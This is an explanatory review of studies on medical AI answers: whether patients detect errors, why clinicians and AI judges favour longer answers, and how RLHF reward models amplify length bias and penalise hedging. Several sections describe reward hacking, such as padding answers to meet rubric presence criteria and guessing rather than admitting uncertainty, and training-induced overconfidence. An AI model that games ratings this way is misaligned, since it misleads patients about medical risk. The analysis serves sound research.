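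If length explained the difference, longer AI replies should have satisfied people more than shorter ones. Kim and colleagues found no significant association between the length of AI replies and satisfaction (a standardised coefficient of 0.10, p = 0.16). Among clinicians' replies, the association was significant, and a reply one standard deviation longer went with satisfaction 0.23 standard deviations higher. They suggest that extreme brevity may put people off, which would fit a benefit that levels off once a reply is long enough. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the internal medicine replies, which were the shortest, at 146 characters on average, and whose length had almost no association with satisfaction.

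The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The researchers tried two AI systems, with and without special prompts, and used the version that clinicians had rated best. The clinicians were writing to their own patients during a working day and could leave out what the patients already knew. A stranger reading the same reply would lack that context.

*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses in Bariatric Patient Inquiries* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) is a German study in which 189 patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery without knowing whether GPT-4o or one of two specialists had written them. GPT-4o's answers averaged 607 characters and the specialists' 262. About 65% of patients preferred the AI answers and 19% the specialists'. The AI answers scored much higher on completeness (4.5 against 3.4) and empathy (4.1 against 3.2),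 but only slightly higher on clarity (4.8 against 4.6).

Unusually, Vedder and colleagues also asked patients whether each answer was the right length, with 1 meaning far too short, 3 ideal and 5 far too long. The specialists scored 2.4 and GPT-4o scored 3.4. Patients thought the specialists wrote too little and GPT-4o slightly too much, which suggests that they weren't simply rewarding length. A separate specialist, who didn't know which answers were AI-generated, judged that 6.5% of the AI answers and 4.5% of the human ones needed correcting. One of the faulty AI answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. The specialist corrected the answers before the survey went out, so the ratings are little evidence of whether patients would have noticed the errors.

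In a smaller study, *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025), 30 people rated replies to nine emotional situations, and the longer replies typically scored higher for compassion. As in the other comparisons of people and chatbots, the longer replies also offered more kinds of support, so it isn't clear whether raters were rewarding the length or the variety of support.

### Do readers notice wrong medical answers?

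Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses and view them to be as valid as doctors*. They collected 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from the online health service HealthTap, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no), and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They then selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones, and ran three experiments with 100 online participants each. Every participant read ten question-and-answer pairs.

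In the first experiment, participants judged whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The second experiment asked what they thought of the answers, without telling them the source. The last four rows of this table give average ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
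|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 47 | 44 | 40 |
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about the same as doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow all three kinds of answer. Accuracy seems to have made some difference, since low-accuracy answers scored a little below high-accuracy ones on most measures. But participants called the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time, so they can rarely have noticed anything seriously wrong.

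Length can't explain this result, because all three kinds of answer were very short and their lengths did not differ significantly. A uniformly confident tone is also an unlikely explanation, because at least one wrong answer was hedged. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 wrongly suggested that the surgery might help, but added that "this is not guaranteed".

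Smooth writing may explain more of it. Participants found AI answers of both kinds easier to understand than the doctors', even though the readability scores did not differ significantly. Some of the doctors' answers were full of typos and unfinished sentences. Nobody varied the smoothness of the writing separately, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Some answers labeled low accuracy may have been acceptable, which would make readers' failure to spot them less alarming. An answer got that label if one physician said yes and three said maybe, so some of these answers were doubtful, not plainly wrong. The physicians also seem to have known they were grading AI, which may have lowered their ratings. When Shekar and colleagues later compared physicians who knew the source with others who didn't, those who knew rated AI answers significantly below doctors' answers for accuracy, while those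 who didn't know saw no significant difference.

The preprint's abstract says low-accuracy AI answers performed "very similar to Doctors' responses, if not more". The later version, in MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, says only that they performed very similarly, which fits the data better. Participants were also imagining someone else's problem, and GPT-3 is several generations old. Newer models make fewer errors, but there is no obvious reason readers would be better at noticing the rest, and the writing around them is probably smoother.

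### Labelling an answer as AI-written

Developers could tell readers that an answer comes from AI and hope that they treat it with more caution. Readers seem to react to such labels, at least in how they feel about an answer. Ruben and colleagues found a loss of trust in their own experiment, and they cite work by Yin and colleagues in which people felt less heard once they learned that a chatbot had written the message they received. Most people who consult an assistant directly already know that it is AI, so labels matter more when a clinic sends replies that AI has drafted.

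Labels don't show readers which answers to doubt. Ruben and colleagues found the same loss of trust for the physicians' replies as for the chatbot's. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, participants read answers labeled as coming from a doctor, AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect on most ratings. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more under the "doctor" label than under the other two, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in low-accuracy answers.

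A warning is more likely to work if it is tied to the individual answer, as when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence. For this to work, the model's confidence must track its accuracy on medical questions, and training must not remove the warning even if raters prefer answers that sound sure.

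## Do clinicians and AI judges prefer longer medical answers?

Patients rarely notice when a medical answer is wrong, so a company that wants accurate health advice has good reason to collect judgements from clinicians, or from AI judges that can grade thousands of answers cheaply. A doctor knows enough to catch the false four-hour rule about warfarin and ibuprofen, but when comparing two answers may still choose the one that contains it, either because that answer is more thorough in other ways or because the doctor read it quickly and missed the error.

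### What clinicians reward

The largest body of evidence comes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 of these choices by more than 730 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The most important for safety were harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (correct facts and adherence to current guidelines). A score of −1 or −2 counts as a failure.

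The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, and Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. To see what drove the votes, they took 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings and tried to predict each choice from different groups of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\ell_{\text{fitted}}}{\ell_0}$$

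Here $\ell_{\text{fitted}}$ is the log-likelihood of the votes under the fitted model, and $\ell_0$ is their log-likelihood if every vote were a coin toss. A value of 0 means the features don't help predict the votes, and 1 means they predict every vote with certainty. The last column of this table converts each value into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the fitted model gave to the clinicians' actual choices.

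| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and infer that these outweigh safety. But only length is clearly superficial. Clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and an answer to the man on warfarin that doesn't mention black stools is both less complete and less safe. The analysis doesn't show how well length alone predicts votes.

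The two groups of features also overlap heavily. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to those three raises it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408 could be credited to either group, because the answers clinicians rated as accurate and harmless were mostly the ones they found clear and complete. The narrow lead of 0.588 over 0.551 is therefore weak evidence of what clinicians care about.

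The individual votes are more informative. Elhassan and colleagues report how often the chosen answer had a lower rating than the rejected one, and how often its rating was no higher. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Rating of the chosen answer, compared with the rejected one | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
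| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

The paper emphasises that 39% to 46% of votes "carry no positive safety signal", a figure that combines the last two rows. Nearly all of those votes are ties, and two acceptable answers to a routine question will often deserve the same score on a five-point scale. When clinicians rated one answer as more accurate, they chose it about 97% of the time, and when they rated one as more harmless, they chose it about 93% of the time.

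This probably makes clinicians look better than they are. The same clinician rated the answers and voted between them, so one who liked an answer for its thoroughness may also have rated it as more accurate. The high agreement shows that clinicians voted consistently with their own ratings, but those ratings could be wrong. A stronger test would have other clinicians check the facts without knowing which answer had won.

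### Are the preferred models the safer ones?

Elhassan and colleagues also used the Bradley-Terry model to rank whole models by clinicians' votes, then compared the ranking with the share of ratings that were failures:

| Preference rank | Model | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on heart tracings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
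| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| 6 | Pixtral Large | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| 12 | GPT-4o | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

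Clinicians' preference rank was almost unrelated to harmlessness failures when the correlations are recomputed from the failure rates in the paper's table (Pearson +0.11, Spearman +0.06). The paper's chart instead reports −0.61 and −0.64. Because rank 1 is the most preferred model, those negative correlations would mean that the models clinicians liked best failed most often. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

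The models did not all answer the same questions, so a correlation near zero would not necessarily mean that developers can learn nothing about safety from votes, which would be worrying. The five models that clinicians tested on images of heart tracings (ECGs) have the five highest accuracy failure rates, and 86.9% of answers in that specialty failed on accuracy. A vote compares two answers to the same question, whereas a failure rate also depends on how hard the questions were. A model tested on many ECGs could therefore win most of its comparisons and still fail often.

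The paper's conclusion contrasts the preference leader's 18.0% harmlessness failure rate with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model". Based on the table, the more conservative model must be Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked second in preference. The third-ranked model had the lowest harmlessness failure rate. The contrast is a good reason not to assume that the most preferred model is the safest, but it is weak evidence that clinicians prefer dangerous models.

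Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking as a remedy. It reverses a vote whenever the rejected answer scored higher on either harmlessness or accuracy, then fits the Bradley-Terry model again. For example, if a clinician votes for the page-long warfarin answer but rates the two-line answer as less harmful, the vote counts as a win for the two-line answer. Several models changed places in the adjusted ranking.

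The method helps when a clinician notices a danger and votes for the answer anyway, which doesn't seem to happen often. It would reverse at most about 6% of the 5,168 fully rated votes, and it leaves ties unchanged. It can't help when the clinician misses the error. The rule is also crude, because a one-point disadvantage on harmlessness reverses a vote even if the chosen answer was far more accurate. The result is still a ranking, so the less dangerous of two dangerous answers wins. Elhassan and colleagues therefore also recommend publishing failure rates directly, which is probably their more useful proposal.

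### Separating length from style and content

MedArena, a website where verified clinicians compare models on their own questions, offers a better test of the effect of length because its researchers controlled for formatting. Wu, Wu and colleagues (*MedArena*, 2026) analysed 1,571 preferences collected up to November 2025. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, about 15% longer than the median of 3,804 for the others.

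The researchers then extended the Bradley-Terry model so that an answer's chance of winning depended on the overall strength of the AI model that wrote it and on the answer's length, bold text, lists, headers and citations. Length no longer had a significant effect. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, being one standard deviation longer raises an answer's estimated chance of winning from 50% to about 53% (95% confidence interval 48% to 58%). A lead of one standard deviation in bold text raises it to about 65%.

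This suggests that doctors don't simply choose the longer answer, although a modest length effect remains possible. The strength term includes the effect of anything a model does habitually, so if a model wins partly because it always writes long answers, the analysis counts that as strength. Longer answers also have more room for bold text, so the effects of length and bold text are hard to separate.

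Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of their choices. They cited depth and detail in about a third of these and accuracy in about a fifth. One doctor called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and asked for something brief, but such complaints seem to have been less common than praise for detail.

Clinicians' votes for more in-depth answers would be less of a problem if they still judged accuracy separately. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The comparisons took place in June 2026, and the answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models. Each physician judged questions in their own specialty. For every pair of answers, they said which was more factually accurate and, separately,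 which was more complete.

The researchers report a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. They calculated it separately for comparisons in which the system's answer was the longer or the shorter of the two:

| System | Accuracy, when longer | Accuracy, when shorter | Completeness, when longer | Completeness, when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 | +54.6 | +12.1 |
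| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 | +16.1 | −39.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 | +18.4 | −37.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 | +29.2 | −41.4 |

Longer answers unsurprisingly looked more complete, but all four systems also did better on accuracy, by 19 to 32 points, when their answer was the longer one. If length affects which answer doctors call accurate, the agreement between their votes and their accuracy ratings in the MOOVE results is less reassuring.

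Part of the gap comes from which systems were compared rather than from answer length. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons and had the lowest accuracy ratings overall, so other systems were more likely to face this weaker opponent when they wrote the longer answer. This can't explain GPT-5.5's own gap, although that gap is based on fairly few longer answers. Longer answers may also have been more accurate, but nobody checked the facts independently. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, which is a reason for caution about its own high scores. It is less of a concern for the effect of length, which also appeared for its competitors.

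Clinicians also differ in how much detail they want. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with the paper's own small model, which was trained to reason about hospital patients. On the paper's benchmark, the small model's answers were about 8,300 characters long and GPT-5's about 3,000. Two orthopaedic surgeons judging spine cases preferred the small model 85.6% of the time, but two family doctors judging obesity cases preferred it 48.0% of the time.

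Their written comments help explain the difference. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, arguing that "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and tests ordered with cost in mind, because they considered exhaustive testing unwise when resources are limited. The study can't show how common either view is, since each group had only two doctors and the groups judged different cases. But a company that collected its ratings mostly from one kind of specialist could end up training an assistant meant for everyone to follow that specialist's preferences.

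### AI judges and length

AI judges seem to favour length more strongly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer the 620 questions that Feng and colleagues had released. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. It marked each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the eight from best to worst.

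An answer twice as long as another ranked an estimated 1.31 places better and scored 0.59 points higher on the rubric. If the relationship holds for smaller differences, an answer 20% longer would rank about a third of a place better. These estimates compare answers to the same question graded by the same judge, and adjust for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list, so they don't just reflect good models writing longer answers. In 200 simulated consultations, the judges graded everything the AI clinician said, and clinicians that said twice as much ranked between 1.66 and 3.00 places better.

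For comparison, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked them, so doubling an answer's length raised its rank about as much as being written by the judge. Self-preference can also outweigh length. When Nagar and colleagues had GPT-5 judge its own answers against those of their much wordier model, it always chose its own.

Ansari and colleagues did not set the length of the answers, and their physician review is incomplete, so some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher ranks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* comes closer to an experiment.

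In that 2026 benchmark, researchers prompted two models to give concise, default or detailed answers to the same clinical cases. Scores rose with length for both models. The detailed answers presumably contained more relevant content, so the higher scores may have been deserved.

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI judges with 71 human experts, whose scores did not correlate with length. To separate length from content, the researchers shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched their questions. Nearly all of these answers should score low if judged on content, but the AI judges kept giving high scores to long answers and stopped giving them only to short ones. The researchers also altered the judges' internal activity directly and concluded from this that verbosity is a major cause of their bias towards AI-written answers.

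This is the clearest evidence that AI judges reward length itself. Although nobody would submit an answer to the wrong question in practice, padding an answer with true but irrelevant facts about vitamin K is a milder form of the same fault.

The preference for longer answers is sometimes weak. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.14 between answer length and the judges' preferences in a comparison of two medical models on 516 questions. Length could still change which model won, however. One of the project's other models, adapted from EuroLLM-22B, beat the original on 59.0% of all questions but on only 45.5% of those where the two answers had similar lengths.

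AI judges are also unreliable substitutes for doctors in other ways. Feng and colleagues gave three AI judges the same pairs of answers the physicians saw. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but often ranked the others differently, and combining the three judges didn't help. The judges agreed with the physicians most on completeness, where both groups tended to favour longer answers.

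### Where expert preference stops tracking accuracy

Clinicians' votes are most informative when the clinicians notice an error in one answer. The MOOVE ratings show that they then nearly always choose the other answer. Training an assistant on such votes would probably make obvious medical mistakes rarer.

Votes become less informative when errors are hard to spot, and errors are harder to spot in long answers. Elhassan and colleagues found some evidence of this when they divided answers by length. For shorter answers, models that clinicians preferred also tended to have higher accuracy ratings (a correlation of 0.62), but for longer answers there was almost no relationship (0.01).

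The finding that preference stops tracking accuracy in long answers would be important if it held up, but it rests on about a dozen models tested on different cases. The same analysis also gives harmlessness failure rates of 22.6% for shorter answers and 49.7% for longer ones, even though no model in the main table has a rate above 18.0%. The two sets of figures can't describe the same ratings, and the paper doesn't explain how they differ. Until it does, the finding is plausible but unconfirmed.

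Limited time is one reason to expect clinicians to prefer longer answers. Clinicians on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds evaluating each pair of answers. Two answers of typical length total about 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which would take more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Many clinicians must have skimmed, and someone who skims can see that an answer is detailed and well organised much more easily than they can find one false sentence in it. Physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues spent a median of 127 seconds, but they had to make five judgements about each pair.

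Clinicians also disagree about what is accurate. Elhassan and colleagues found that raters agreed less on accuracy than on harmlessness or on broader qualities such as awareness of context. Some of this disagreement is probably legitimate, because guidelines vary between countries and many cases leave out important details. But it makes a single vote a noisy measure of accuracy, even when the clinician reads carefully.

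Ties in accuracy may matter most for training. In more than a third of the MOOVE votes, the clinician rated both answers as equally accurate and still picked one. The available evidence suggests that completeness, clarity and formatting decided those votes, with length playing a smaller or less certain part. Each vote may be reasonable, but a reward model trained on many of them will learn to score those qualities as well as accuracy.

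## Why would training on ratings lengthen answers?

Clinicians often choose the longer of two medical answers, though the preference may be slight after accounting for formatting and other qualities. Even a slight preference can change an assistant a great deal, because training pushes it towards whatever scores highest rather than towards the mix of answers that raters would have chosen.

### How a preference for length gets into the scores

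Suppose raters compare answers that differ only in length, and pick the one with 100 extra words 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a gap of 0.5 between the two scores, so the reward model learns to add half a point per 100 words. Suppose also that when two answers are identical except for an error in one, raters pick the error-free one 73% of the time. The reward model then learns to subtract one point for an error.

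Now compare two answers for the man on warfarin, one of which is 300 words longer but includes the false four-hour rule. The extra length earns it 1.5 points and the error costs it 1, so it leads by 0.5:

$$P(\text{long answer wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.5-1)}}\approx 0.62$$

Raters pick the answer with the dangerous mistake about 62% of the time. At these rates, 200 extra words offset one error. If raters notice only half of such errors, they pick the error-free answer about 62% of the time instead of 73%. The penalty for an error then falls to about 0.47 points, which fewer than 100 extra words offset.

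These numbers are invented, but reward models have shown a similar bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three datasets of non-medical answers. People labelled one, upvotes on technical forums supplied the labels for another, and a language model generated the third. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels only 56% to 63% of the time. But when reward models trained on these datasets scored several answers to the same prompt, the scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

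The reward models seem to have relied on length because it was easy to learn. They gave both answers nearly the same score on most training pairs. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most of the cases where the models ranked the wrong answer first.

Singhal and colleagues also tried removing pairs of answers until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the human-labelled dataset, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of that drop may come from having less data. On the technical questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, still well above guessing, so the reward model for those questions had learned something besides length.

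### How training magnifies a small preference

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the assistant that maximises the reward model's score minus the drift penalty, which has weight $\beta$:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B gives the odds of writing one rather than the other:

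$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the exponential of the reward gap divided by the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model gives the man one of only two answers, and writes the long, flawed one 10% of the time. Its odds are 1 to 9, and it leads by 0.5 points as before. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

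| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of long, flawed answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 23% |
| 0.12 | 64.5 | 88% |
| 0.04 | about 268,000 | over 99.99% |

With a weight of 1, the odds are multiplied by the raters' odds of 62 to 38. With a weight of 0.04, they are multiplied by that ratio raised to the 25th power, so the assistant nearly always does what raters preferred in only 62% of their choices. The weights in the last two rows are realistic, since Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard setting and 0.12 as a strong restraint. Larger values stopped their training from working properly.

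Real assistants change less than this because training usually stops well short of the optimum. The weight also means little on its own, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The table shows why a narrow majority among raters can still produce a large effect, but for these two reasons it can't be used to predict the size of that effect in a real assistant.

Repeating the process can increase the shift. Some developers have the newest model write answers, collect judgements of them, train on those judgements and start again. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that the features of a model's answers moved further from the original human preferences with each round. If drift is measured only from the previous round's model, the multipliers compound, so three rounds that each triple the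 odds multiply them by 27.

However, training can only magnify what the starting model already does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a behaviour grows when it is over-represented among high-scoring answers, but hardly changes if the starting model almost always responds the same way. If the model had one chance in a billion of stating the four-hour rule, even the largest multiplier in the table would leave that chance below 0.03%. Facts that the model almost always gets right should therefore be fairly safe, while those it sometimes gets wrong are more at risk.

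### What happened to length in practice

Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on small Llama models with each of their three reward models. They measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To see how much of the improvement came from length, they compared the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length and gave the most points to answers near a chosen target. AI judges then compared each trained model with its starting model:

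| Dataset | Length before and after RLHF | Share of score gain not explained by length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length worked about as well as one learned from preferences. A bias towards length in AI judges may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. On the web questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model had a win rate of only 48%, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained on length alone (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty kept the model from adding repetitive filler, so it had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

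The experiment used old, small models and didn't check whether the extra description was true. It remains the clearest demonstration that RLHF can raise reward scores mostly by making answers longer.

### Why checklists favour adding claims

A rubric can favor longer answers even though it gives points only for particular content, because an answer with more claims has more chances to include that content. Suppose a right claim earns 5 points and a wrong one loses none. If the assistant has a probability $p$ of being right, adding the claim gains $5p$ points on average. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim has any chance of being right, even if it is almost certainly wrong.

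If a wrong claim costs 10 points, adding it pays only when

$$5p-10(1-p)>0,\quad\text{so}\quad p>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The assistant should then add a claim only if it is more than 67% confident. In general, if a correct claim brings a gain of $g$ and a wrong one a loss of $c$, the threshold is $c/(g+c)$.

That threshold is too low for advice that could cause a serious bleed. For an assistant to state a rule about spacing two drugs only when it is at least 95% confident, the penalty for a wrong rule would have to be 95 points if a correct one earns 5. The penalty also applies only if the grader catches the mistake. If the grader catches only a quarter of wrong claims, a 10-point penalty averages 2.5 points per wrong claim, and the threshold drops from 67% to 33%. True statements that no criterion mentions, such as the facts about vitamin K, don't change the score, so the rubric does not discourage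 padding.

Rubrics can heavily reward additions. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2% of the rubric weight in one medical training run went to criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A stock sentence at the end can satisfy a criterion for advising the user to consult a professional, even if the rest of the answer handles the risk badly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that longer answers in that run met more of the presence criteria, while length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that check for the absence of something.

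*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so that a model can't easily rely on a fixed template. This could discourage stock sentences, but it wouldn't penalize a wrong claim that no criterion covers.

### Why training also discourages hedging

Raters' choices can shape tone as well as length. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score short replies to questions about capital cities, worded with 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm 100% certain" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies implies a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred.

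The human choices used to train that reward model were much less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked emphasis. A dislike of hedging is enough to make an assistant sound sure, because people read unhedged answers as confident. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words of a reply, participants were willing to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

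Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to identical answers. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, even when people had rejected the answer. Models also stated higher confidence after RLHF or DPO training than before it.

In Leng and colleagues' main experiments, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration. An assistant can therefore be right more often and still give patients less warning when it is wrong. The researchers reduced the problem by retraining the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. In one test on school maths problems, this cut calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary RLHF.

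Tests with right-or-wrong grading also encourage assistants to answer when they are unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing is always the better strategy. Under that scoring, an assistant that is 30% sure of the safe gap between two drugs scores higher on average by stating it than by saying it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

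Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that uses the same arithmetic as the rubric penalty. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. They also want the instructions to state the threshold so that a model can adjust to it. Benchmarks affect an assistant only if developers train or select models to do well on them. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which RLHF and DPO reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions.

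### When reward models penalise length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). A model with no length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases.

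| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is padded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picked the padded answer. The four newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, more often chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Training on their scores could therefore make some answers shorter. But this test used padded maths answers, and the bias may not carry over to other subjects. On a broader benchmark that includes safety and general chat, newer models' scores still rose with length, though less steeply than the older model's.

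The bias against hedging has persisted more than the bias toward length, so fixing a reward model's preference for length doesn't fix its preference for sounding sure. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer made the five models pick it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The older model, which Zhou and colleagues had tested, had the smallest drop, at 9.4 points, but it had little accuracy to lose. The newer models dropped by 23 to 31 points.

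Penalizing length may make overconfidence worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model using scores from the Skywork Llama 8B reward model, with points subtracted for each token. With the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions.

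They attribute the rise in confidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging because hedging takes words. They don't establish why trivia accuracy fell so far. Without the penalty, training barely changed confidence or trivia accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that preference training always makes a model overconfident or less accurate. However, the starting model was already a finished assistant, so earlier training may have already had these effects.

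### Length as information

A preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because longer answers usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times over lost to the originals more often than they beat them, as did answers filled with unrelated details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. The judge therefore seems to have rewarded added information rather than length itself.

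This is more favourable to AI judges than the experiment in which they gave high scores to long answers that didn't match their questions. Hu and colleagues' judge may have done better because it could compare two answers side by side, which makes repetition and irrelevance easier to notice.

Rewarding information doesn't necessarily reward accuracy. Hu and colleagues measured information by how unpredictable the text was, and a false rule about how far apart to take two drugs can be as unpredictable as a true one. They treat correctness as a separate quality, which the judge still has to recognise.

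### What more claims would do to accuracy

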